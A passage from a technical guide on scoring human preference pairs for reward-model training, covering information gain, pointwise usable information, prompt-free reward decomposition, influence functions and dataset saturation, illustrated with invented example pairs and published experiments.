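| A: one wrong step | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0 |
| B: refusal against compliance | 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| C: style only | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.53 |

Pair C also shows that the two definitions agree. Before the label, each model has a 0.5 probability of being right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Whichever response wins, one model's probability rises to 0.9 and the other's falls to 0.1. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the label provides 0.53 bits of information.

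When the models differ only slightly, the gain is approximately 0.72 · p(1 − p) · v, where p is their average prediction and v is the variance of their reward gaps. The same product determines how much a pair raises the determinant of the Fisher information, so the two measures rank such pairs in the same order if both use the same variances. The approximation gives 0.0042 bits for B and 0.87 bits for C, but the value for C is far above the exact one because the models differ too much for the approximation to hold.

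### Toss-ups and blind spots

Unlike label entropy, information gain can distinguish a pair that people disagree about from one that the models haven't learned yet, because the gain falls to zero once the models have learned to predict how people disagree.

Suppose a third model, which predicts 0.5 on C, is as plausible as the other two. The gain on C is then 0.35 bits. If ten annotators label the pair and split five to five, each confident model is wrong on half the labels. The probability of the third model therefore rises from one third to 99%, and the gain falls to 0.006 bits. The label entropy is still 1 bit, so the toss-up rule would keep selecting C for labeling.

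This requires a model that can represent an even split. With only the two original models, five votes each way leave both equally plausible, and the gain returns to 0.53 bits. Retraining the models on the new labels, instead of only changing their weights in the average, should move both predictions towards 0.5.

Until that happens, C ranks first, as it did with the determinant, even if the team cares only about substance. Houlsby and colleagues derive a version of the formula that ignores information about "nuisance" parameters. If the weight on style were one, C would score zero, because its label provides no information about the weight on substance. But a neural reward model has no single parameter for style, so it is hard to specify what to ignore.

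The zero for pair A is the more serious problem. Annotators agree on this pair, but both models predict 0.55 because they failed to notice the wrong step. The formula uses only the predictions, so it would also give zero if 55% of annotators preferred the chosen response and 0.55 were correct. Selection therefore skips A, as it did with Fisher information.

Models that all start from the same pretrained language model are likely to share blind spots. If its features don't capture a difference between two responses, every scoring layer built on them will predict close to even odds. Starting from different language models may help, but it takes much more compute.

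### From volume removal to information gain

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing examples, using small datasets and Gaussian processes, which provide their own uncertainty estimates. Three of the datasets consisted of preferences constructed from numerical data. BALD was the best method or among the best on every dataset. Selecting by label entropy did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy examples at the boundary between two classes, but matched BALD on many of the real datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that those real datasets contain little noise. Human preferences are much noisier, so the difference between BALD and label entropy should matter more for them.

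Robotics researchers tried volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017, before they took up information gain. Each answer multiplies the weight of every plausible reward function by the probability that the function gave to that answer, and the method asks the question that is expected to remove the most weight. For a question with two answers, the expected weight removed is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. It is 0.495 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.5 for C. Since it depends only on the average, volume removal ranks pairs exactly as label entropy does.

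In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that the expected loss is highest when both options are identical. Every reward function then predicts 0.5, and the answer contains no information. They attribute the method's practical success to imperfect optimisation, which often stopped at a more useful question.

Even when the options differ, they can be too close to tell apart. In one example, a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which hardly anyone could answer reliably. Information gain subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it favours questions that the person can answer with confidence, whichever reward function is true.

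In four simulated tasks with 100 artificial users, choosing questions by information gain led to faster reward learning than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also recruited 15 people for two of the simulations and 12 for a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. All the rewards were linear in a few hand-designed features. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines comparisons with demonstrations, also reports an advantage for information gain over volume removal.

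Measuring value in bits also gives a way to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's cost from its information gain, and prove that it is best to stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. The cost is hard to set because someone has to decide how many bits a label must provide to be worth its price.

### Choosing a batch

As with Fisher information, a repeated pair adds less to a batch than it did the first time. With the two original models, one label on C provides 0.53 bits and two provide 0.74, so the second adds only 0.21.

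BatchBALD (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) accounts for overlap between the pairs in a batch by calculating the mutual information between the parameters and all the batch's labels together. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of labels, which means 1,024 combinations for ten pairs and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) instead uses determinantal point processes, which draw random sets that are unlikely to contain similar items. It adapts them so that informative questions are also more likely to be chosen.

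### Obtaining several plausible models

The formula requires sampling models from the posterior, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five approximations.

| Method | Where the different models come from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Separate training runs with different starting weights and data order | A full training run and a stored network for every model |
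| Dropout | One network, with a random part of it switched off for each prediction | Little extra training, but often a poor estimate of uncertainty |
| Laplace approximation | Random draws from a bell curve around the trained weights, with a width based on the curvature of the loss | Retraining and recalculating the curvature after new labels |
| Last-layer posterior | Random draws of the score layer's weights | Hundreds of sampling steps per update, and all models share the same features |
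| Subspace inference | Random draws along a limited number of directions in the space of all weights | A short training run to find the directions, and no estimate of uncertainty outside them |

Zhou and Biyik propose subspace inference. It is based on earlier findings that networks have far more parameters than they need, so a small number of directions in parameter space may capture most of the useful variation.

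1. Train the network briefly on a few labelled pairs (eight in most of the experiments), and save its weights at regular intervals.
2. Find the main directions in which the weights moved. The experiments used 200 directions.
3. Place a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along these directions.
4. Draw 100 positions, turn each into a complete network, and calculate the information gain of every candidate pair.
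5. Request a label for the best pair, update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, and return to step 4.

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. Here each label is a measurement, and the filter uses only the newest one for each update, while the other methods retrain on all the labels so far. As a result, a run of subspace inference took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for the last-layer posterior. An ensemble of five took roughly five times as long as subspace inference.

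But the filter works poorly when the model is confidently wrong. The update shrinks as p(1 − p) shrinks, so a surprising label on such a pair hardly changes the model, whereas the standard loss would produce a large update.

### Experiments on control tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested the five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or a robotic hand twirl a pen. Each method chose 60 pairs of short movement sequences from a pool of 150,000. The labels came from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the tasks' true rewards, which made roughly 5% to 15% of the labels wrong.

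For each method, the experiments compared pairs selected by information gain with randomly selected pairs. The outcome measure was the model's log-likelihood on test labels, averaged over the course of labelling and rescaled.

| Method | Improvement over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer posterior | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
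| Subspace inference | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With selected pairs, subspace inference scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, but selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random added only about 0.01. Subspace inference therefore did better with random pairs than the ensemble did with selected ones. Its advantage comes mainly from learning more from any small set of labels, so the study is better evidence for the training method than for choosing pairs by information gain.

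Information gain was the best selection rule overall, followed by disagreement and then label entropy. With disagreement or label entropy, subspace inference and the last-layer posterior did no better than with random pairs. When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from many crowd workers, information gain didn't beat random selection with any of the five methods. They suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator cannot represent. Preference datasets for language models usually pool many annotators too.

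*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compares information gain with disagreement, which treats each model's prediction as a vote. If a share s of the models votes for the first response, disagreement is s(1 − s). This measure ignores the models' confidence. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same disagreement as 0.9 and 0.1, even though the information gain from 0.51 and 0.49 is only 0.0003 bits. Predictions of 0.95 and 0.55 have zero disagreement but an information gain of 0.17 bits.

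Shin and colleagues first checked whether their control tasks required a reward model. On many of them, a policy trained with every reward set to zero did about as well as one trained with the true rewards, so they focused on five tasks where uninformative rewards clearly hurt performance. The table shows the final policies' performance on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained with the true rewards.

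| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

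Shin and colleagues recommend ensemble disagreement, which was best on three of the five tasks. They write that it beat random selection on all five, but in their results random pairs did better on merging traffic. Each figure averages only three runs. With an average less sensitive to outliers, information gain's score on the kitchen task fell from 158.8 to 102.8, while disagreement's rose from 105.0 to 138.5. On the mazes and the running task, disagreement's lead over information gain shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

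The simulated annotator also always preferred the sequence with the higher true reward. Without noisy labels, recognising toss-ups gives information gain little advantage. Policy performance may be too coarse a test, since Zhou and Biyik found that reward models with clearly different test likelihoods produced similar policies. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that disagreement is the better rule.

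None of these experiments used language. In the closest comparison on text, by Shen, Sun and Ton, BatchBALD did worse than selecting pairs by the determinant of the Fisher information. A reward model trained on pairs chosen by InfoMax, the related rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, was only slightly better than one trained on random pairs. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether subspace inference will work for reward models the size of a large language model. In their closest test, they fine-tuned a pretrained image network, froze it, and applied subspace inference only to the small network that produced the score. Selected pairs were better than random ones overall, but the results varied across the three tasks.

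### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Low information gain combined with high label entropy can mean that people are evenly split between the responses, or that all the models miss the same important difference. Comparing the models' probabilities with single labels may not distinguish these cases, because a model that misses the decisive error will be right about half the time, which matches its prediction of about 0.5. Labels from several annotators per pair can distinguish them. If five people independently choose the same response on most of these pairs while every model stays near 0.5, the models are missing something that people can see.

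Overconfidence makes the estimate too high. If both models' reward gaps on C were three times as large, their predictions would be 0.999 and 0.001, and the information gain would rise from 0.53 to 0.985 bits, even though each model would rank the responses the same way. In this case, comparing the predictions with labels helps detect the error. If the models are right on only 80% of the pairs where they predict a winner with 95% confidence, their information gains are probably too high.

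A ranking that changes with the random seed is another warning. With five models and 150,000 candidates, some pairs will reach the top because the models differ on them by chance. A simple test is to train a second ensemble on the same labels and check whether it ranks the same pairs highly.

The approximation can also cause errors. Houlsby and colleagues compared two fast approximations against extensive sampling on a small medical dataset. The example chosen with the better approximation provided about 7.5% less information than the best available example, while the one chosen with the Laplace approximation provided about 41% less. A team can run the same check by applying a more compute-intensive method to a few hundred candidates.

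The most direct way to test the estimates is to spend part of the labelling budget on random pairs and train a second reward model on them. If the model trained on an equal number of selected pairs is no better on held-out data, the estimates aren't helping. Dropout with information gain did no better than random selection in this kind of test by Zhou and Biyik, and it did worse on all five of Shin and colleagues' main tasks.

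## Scoring a pair after its label is known

Expected information gain averages over the two labels an annotator might give. Once the annotator has answered, a team can use the actual label to decide whether to train on the pair, correct its label or leave it out.

### How predictable the label was

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an input helps a particular kind of model predict its label. They start from a weakness of mutual information. Encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, yet a language model can no longer make much of the text. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined in 2019, counts only what a given family of models, V, can extract:

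usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about the label Y that these models can reach without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can reach with it. Ethayarajh and colleagues add a version for single examples, called pointwise V-information or PVI:

PVI = log₂ p(label, with the input) − log₂ p(label, without the input).

The calculation normally takes two training runs. One model trains on the real inputs, and the other trains on empty strings, so it learns only how often each label occurs. Both then predict the labels of held-out examples, because a model that has memorised an example would give its label a high probability even if the label was wrong. To score a whole preference dataset, a team can split it into five parts and score each part with models trained on the other four.

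A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't need the second run, because it gives two empty responses a reward gap of 0 and therefore a probability of 0.5. That probability is correct if the preferred response comes first in half the pairs. The score is then 1 + log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label.

| Pair | Probability of the label | PVI (bits) | PVI if the label were reversed |
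|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong step | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| B: refusal against compliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | −2.07 |
| C: style only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Fisher information ranks the same pairs C, B, A. The orders differ because PVI measures how well the model predicts the label, while Fisher information measures how much knowing the label would reduce uncertainty about the weights.

A high PVI is therefore not a reason to collect more pairs of the same kind. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) treats PVI as a measure of difficulty, with high values for easy examples. A thousand pairs like B would each score 0.82 bits even though most of them would be redundant. A score near zero, like high label entropy, doesn't distinguish disagreement between annotators from a difference the model has missed.

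### What negative scores suggest

A negative PVI means the model would have predicted the label better by ignoring the input. With balanced labels, this happens exactly when the model gives the rejected response the higher score.

A low score may be caused by a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged some of the ten lowest-scoring test sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, to be mislabelled. For instance, "Cynthia chewed" is labelled "ungrammatical" and has a PVI of −3.5 bits, although "chew" doesn't need an object. They also found that annotators agreed less on low-scoring examples. But the label may be right and the model wrong, as with the single-letter bug in the Go program, which a reward model misranked despite a correct label.

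Dropping every pair with a negative score is therefore drastic. If the model is right on 72% of held-out pairs, this rule removes the other 28%, including all the pairs that could correct the model's mistakes. Sending the most negative pairs to a second annotator costs more but can tell the two causes apart.

The scores are also likely to be noisier for preferences than for the tasks Ethayarajh and colleagues tested them on. Scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, which contains less usable information. The average score on SNLI was about 1.2 bits out of a possible 1.6. A preference model with 72.5% accuracy and well-calibrated probabilities extracts only 0.15 to 0.45 bits out of a possible 1, depending on how its confidence varies between pairs. It would be sensible to repeat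 the calculation with another random seed before removing anything.

Ethayarajh later helped build a preference dataset with the techniques from this work. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, available on Hugging Face, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit. Earlier comments gain votes just by being visible for longer, so the preferred comment in each pair is one that scored higher despite being posted later. The creators randomised the order within pairs so that the labels are roughly balanced. A FLAN-T5-xl language model fine-tuned on all the training pairs reached an accuracy of 72% to 73%, ranging from 65% to 80% across forums.

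Training on fewer pairs sometimes worked better. On the cooking forum, the creators kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score, and at most five pairs from each post. Accuracy rose on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and did not fall on pairs with higher ratios. This supports pruning by preference strength, as measured by votes, but doesn't test PVI. The cap on pairs per post may also explain part of the gain, because the same comment appears in many pairs and a model can easily overfit to it.

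### Which part of the input carries the lesson

PVI can also show what a model relies on to predict a label. The method is to remove part of the input, train a new model on what remains, and see how many bits are left.

The task in SNLI is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT, a small language model, could extract 1.06 to 1.31 bits from the full input, depending on the class. With the words shuffled, it could still extract 0.98 to 1.22 bits. The premise alone provided no usable information, as expected, but the hypothesis alone provided 0.55 to 0.59 bits. About half of the usable information therefore came from quirks in how people had written the hypotheses, which the model could use without comparing the two sentences. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, 50 words provided 0.49 of the 0.72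 usable bits.

The same test works on preference pairs. A model trained on the two responses without the prompt shows how much of the label can be predicted without the question. A model trained only on the two lengths shows how much a preference for longer answers would explain. Suppose the model without prompts gives the refusal in pair B a probability of 0.85. The responses alone then provide 0.77 of the pair's 0.82 bits, so a reward model can get this pair right without learning what makes a request harmful.

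Subtracting the bits for one part from the bits for another can mislead, because the parts may overlap, as length and level of detail partly do. Conditional usable information deals with this by comparing a model trained on length alone with one trained on length and text. In the dataset of offensive posts, the 50 words still added 0.482 bits for a model already given the post's sentiment, so hardly any of the information they provided overlapped with sentiment.

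### Separating the prompt from the responses

A reward model that ignores prompts can still fit its training data, because almost every pair of responses occurs with only one prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs of this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark scores. When they replaced the prompts in two of its training datasets with random ones, the reward gaps between paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

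Mao and colleagues split each reward gap into the sum of two parts, without using an extra model. The prompt-free gap is meant to show which response the model would score higher without the prompt, and the prompt-related gap is what the prompt adds.

1. Compute the reward gap between the two responses under their own prompt and under a sample of other prompts from the dataset.
2. Weight each prompt by how likely it is to have led to these two responses. If nobody can compute that probability, give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others.
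3. Search for the number t at which the weighted average of σ(gap − t) is exactly 0.5. This is the prompt-free gap, and the rest of the original gap is prompt-related.

The value is 0.5 because the prompt-related part should favour neither response until the prompt is known. Mao and colleagues prove that this solution makes the labels implied by the prompt-related part as uncertain as possible overall, and that these labels share no information with the prompt-free preference.

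Two reward models can both give pair B a gap of 2 under its own, harmful prompt but differ under a harmless prompt, for which the refusal would be a bad answer. Suppose the gap under the harmless prompt is −2 in the first model and 1.6 in the second. With equal weights for the two prompts, t is 0 for the first model and 1.8 for the second. Both have the same training loss on B, although the first has learned when to refuse and the second has mostly learned to score refusals higher under either prompt.

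Averaging the rewards over prompts would be unreliable, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require them to have the same scale across prompts. In the paper's example, one response scores a million points higher than the other under 0.1% of prompts and one point lower under the rest, so its average reward is far higher. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because each prompt can contribute at most 1.

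Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap, which is the chosen response's prompt-free reward minus the rejected one's, to decide which pairs to train on at each step. They calculate the gap for each pair in a batch, separate low values from high ones with a clustering algorithm, and use the boundary to update a moving threshold. They train on the pairs below the threshold, which favours pairs whose label contradicts the model's prompt-free preference. The other pairs return to the pool a limited number of times, because a pair that is unhelpful now may be useful later.

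Two tests used altered versions of SHP. In one, the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs. In the other, Mao and colleagues took half the data and added a copy of each pair. Each copy had its label reversed and an instruction in the prompt to make the answer as short or as long as possible. A model can fit both the original and the copy only if it uses the prompt. Two further tests used 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in percent. RRM is an earlier method that adds artificial prompt-response pairs to the training data.

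| Base model | Training data | Standard | RRM | Prioritised by prompt-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SHP, longer response usually chosen | 50.6 | – | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SHP with reversed copies | 46.4 | – | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | RLHFlow | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | RLHFlow | 66 | 70 | 75 |

Training on the original pairs without the reversed copies gave 52.0, so prioritising undid nearly all the damage from the copies. With Llama 3 8B on RLHFlow, accuracy rose from 67 to 81 on safety and from 78 to 89 on reasoning. Only the small models on altered data stayed close to chance.

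The gains carried over to policies. Mao and colleagues trained reward models on SHP and used them to choose among responses from Llama 3 8B. Picking the best of 32 responses gave length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 35.8% with the standard reward model, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with their own. Training with DPO on the best and worst responses gave 30.5%, 39.5% and 40.6%, so their advantage over RRM was small in that setting.

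It is less clear that the separation itself produced these gains. A pair with a low prompt-free gap will often also have a low total gap, and neither baseline tests whether training more on pairs with a low total gap would have produced the same gains. The split also depends on the weight in step 2. If the pair's own prompt gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may not divide into a sum, so they use the split only to order the training data, not to score responses.

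A preference that ignores the prompt is not always a prejudice, since clear writing is better than garbled writing under almost any prompt. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer more detailed responses, which tend to be longer, so a reward model will almost inevitably learn some preference for length. Mislabelled pairs also contradict the model's preferences, so the rule will tend to favour them.

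### The effect of one pair on a validation set

Both scores so far describe how a model ranks a pair. Influence functions estimate how the pair affects the model's performance on other data. They come from robust statistics, where they help find data points that distort an estimate. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to reward models.

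Suppose we increase the weight of training pair i very slightly and retrain. The best parameters shift in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a validation set, ∇L_val, gives the resulting change in that loss:

influence of pair i = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

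A pair with negative influence helps, because giving it more weight lowers the validation loss, and a pair with positive influence does harm. For a linear score, H is the sum of the pairs' Fisher information matrices, up to scaling, so H⁻¹ reduces a pair's influence in directions that many other pairs already cover.

The table shows the influence of the invented pairs on three validation sets of one pair each. The Hessian includes A, B and C once each, plus the identity matrix to keep it invertible.

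| Training pair | Validation: a pair like A | Validation: a pair like C | Validation: C with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| B, mislabelled | +0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The wrong label on B does about seven times as much harm as the right label does good, because the model gives the right label a probability of 0.88 and the wrong one 0.12. Labeling errors on clear comparisons should therefore stand out. The label on C has no effect on a test of wrong steps, but it helps a lot if the validation annotator shares the training annotator's taste and does equal harm if not.

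### Approximations and their cost

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. Min and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Even these matrices have 42 million parameters, so the Hessian would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries.

Min and colleagues use an approximation called DataInf. It computes an inverse from each pair's gradient and averages the inverses, whereas an exact calculation would combine the pairs before inverting. Each inverse then has a simple formula, and the influence reduces to dot products between gradients. Storing the gradients for 100,000 pairs would take 16 terabytes, so DataInf recomputes them. Min and colleagues instead compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products, which reduces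 the total to about 26 gigabytes.

For 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. Trying a different validation set then requires only the gradients of the new validation pairs. DataInf's error could grow with the square of a layer's size in the worst case, and nobody can check it against exact values for a model this large, so the best test of the scores is whether they find bad labels.

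### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues planted labelling errors in two copies of a set of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one copy to favour longer responses, and 4.17% in the other to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The validation set for length bias contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective.

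The measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, where guessing gives 0.5. The other scores reached about 0.6. One of them, self-confidence, is the model's probability for the given label, so it orders balanced pairs the same way as PVI. At the same false-alarm rate, influence also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when those models were asked which response was more helpful, though both are now old.

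The comparison between influence and self-confidence is somewhat unequal. A reward model trained on labels that favour length learns to favour length too, so its confidence in a biased label isn't low. A team can measure influence on a validation set built to expose this bias, but only if it already suspects the bias.

People checked the original HH-RLHF labels of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the set of short responses, and of 100 random pairs.

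| Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Selecting pairs by influence raised the share that were mislabelled from 13% to 47%, which would save people a lot of work when re-checking labels. But automatically reversing all 100 labels would have corrupted 38 correct ones. Min and colleagues found that reversing the labels of harmful pairs in the altered datasets improved accuracy on the two validation sets. But they had used those sets to choose which labels to reverse, so the improvement does not show that the reward model got better in general.

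They also simulated an expert who labels 432 pairs and a non-expert who labels 8,218. Both judge responses by the same four ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, but weight them differently. Adjusting the non-expert's weights to separate helpful pairs from harmful ones raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Real annotators would probably also disagree about the ratings themselves, and few would revise their approach based on thousands of scores.

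### Pruning by influence

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested whether removing harmful pairs improves the reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the TL;DR dataset and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. To save computation, they left out the summarized posts, so the reward model could learn only preferences that don't depend on the post. For each of 100 validation pairs, they approximated H⁻¹ with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of equations step by step. They then removed the training pairs with the most harmful average influence and retrained the model from the beginning.

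The best result came from removing 10% of the pairs, which raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all of them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias say the gain isn't statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on a single accuracy is about 3 percentage points. Removing 15% did no harm, which may be the more useful finding.

They compared influence with gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients. Gradient similarity was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

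Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the Hessian hardly matters for helpful pairs because these pairs lie in flat regions of the loss. If so, the two methods should agree on which pairs are helpful, but their agreement was close to chance. The methods agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs, where their results differed. One small dataset is not enough to explain this or to choose between the methods.

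### Choosing the validation set

An influence score is always relative to a particular validation set. In their tests, Min and colleagues detected a bias better with validation sets built to expose it than with sets that had the opposite tendency or with the full validation data. As few as 50 pairs were enough, and their source mattered more than their number. When the pairs came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the AUC fell to 0.620, barely above that of scores that use no validation set.

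A few validation pairs can dominate the result, because the formula adds up the validation gradients and pairs with distant responses tend to have large ones. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) guards against a similar problem in pruning reasoning examples. It ranks the training examples separately for each validation question, averages the ranks, and removes an example only if both its average rank and its average influence pass a threshold. *PRISM* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning data (not the feedback dataset of the same name), instead weights each target example by how strongly the current model already prefers the desired response. Neither method was designed for pruning preference pairs, but both show that the same validation examples can produce different scores depending on how they are combined.

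Compressed gradients let a team add validation sets with little extra computation, so it can calculate influence separately for areas such as safety, mathematics and writing. In the invented example, the mislabelled B harms performance on one set and improves it on none, which is a good reason to check its label. C improves performance on one set and harms it on another, and rechecking its label won't help until the team decides whose taste in style the reward model should follow.

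## Measuring a whole dataset

The pairs with the best individual scores may not make the best dataset, because pairs can repeat one another. Ten pairs like B have the same total squared distance as five like B plus five like C, but the ten like B don't measure the weight on style. The determinant of the Fisher information accounts for this repetition because it scores a batch as a whole.

How much a comparison teaches can also depend on the other comparisons in the dataset. Suppose annotators have compared response W with X, and Y with Z, and the reward model treats the four responses as unrelated. These two labels provide no evidence about whether W is better than Z. A label comparing X with Y would also provide none by itself, but the three labels together provide some because they link W to Z. The determinant doesn't show this effect because it measures total uncertainty about all four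 responses, and by that measure labels have diminishing returns.

### How quickly a dataset saturates

The simplest test for repetition is to train on random samples of increasing size. Shen and colleagues did this in 2024 with the four datasets from their similarity experiment. Their saturation curves show what share of the final held-out accuracy the model reaches with each share of the data. If a curve rises quickly and then flattens, most of the pairs add little to what the model learns from the others.

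Reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the pairs, depending on the base model. Those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. The accuracy curves were flatter for larger models, but the order of the datasets stayed the same.

The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the final accuracy is 70%, the threshold is 66.5%, or 83% of the improvement over guessing. If the final accuracy is 60%, the threshold is 57%, or 70% of the improvement. Datasets with noisy labels can therefore seem to saturate early. Subtracting 50 points from both accuracies before dividing avoids this.

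The datasets also differ in size, so the same percentage means a different number of pairs in each. Between 10% and 25% of the 140,000 pairs in HH-RLHF is 14,000 to 35,000, while half of the roughly 30,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF is 15,000, so the two may need similar numbers of pairs. Shen and colleagues argue that size doesn't explain the difference, because their Chatbot Arena data is about as large as PKU-SafeRLHF and saturates sooner. Comparing the curves at equal numbers of pairs would test this more directly.

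The gain from doubling the data is another way to summarise the same experiment. Earlier estimates differed. One team working on summaries found a gain of 1.1% per doubling up to 65,000 pairs, while Llama 2's developers still saw improvement at 2.9 million. In the 2024 experiments, PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. Models with 7 billion parameters gained less than smaller ones on every dataset.

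On RewardBench, more data often failed to help, and the source of the data mattered more than the amount. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, whatever the sample size. In one comparison, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues conclude that composition may matter more than scale. They ask the creators of new datasets to report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the full dataset than on 10% to 25% of it.

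These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and datasets of at most about 200,000 pairs. When discussing label noise, Shen and colleagues also say that most of their models were too weak at reasoning and difficult chat comparisons to examine differences properly. Some of the flat curves may therefore reflect weak models more than repetitive data.

### What larger datasets have shown since

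In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more data, collecting 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange forums and treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training data |
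|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Detect planted errors, or well-written answers that are off topic or incomplete | The loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Recognise correct answers in maths, code and general knowledge | The loss fell on more of the tests for larger models, and little or not at all for small ones |
| Subjective | Match the preferences of a few people or an AI judge | No clear trend |

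Millions of votes taught the models more about wrong steps, as in invented pair A, but not about whose taste to follow, as in pair C. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the missing trend partly to style, because their models became more neutral about style as training continued, while some subjective tests favour longer or richer answers.

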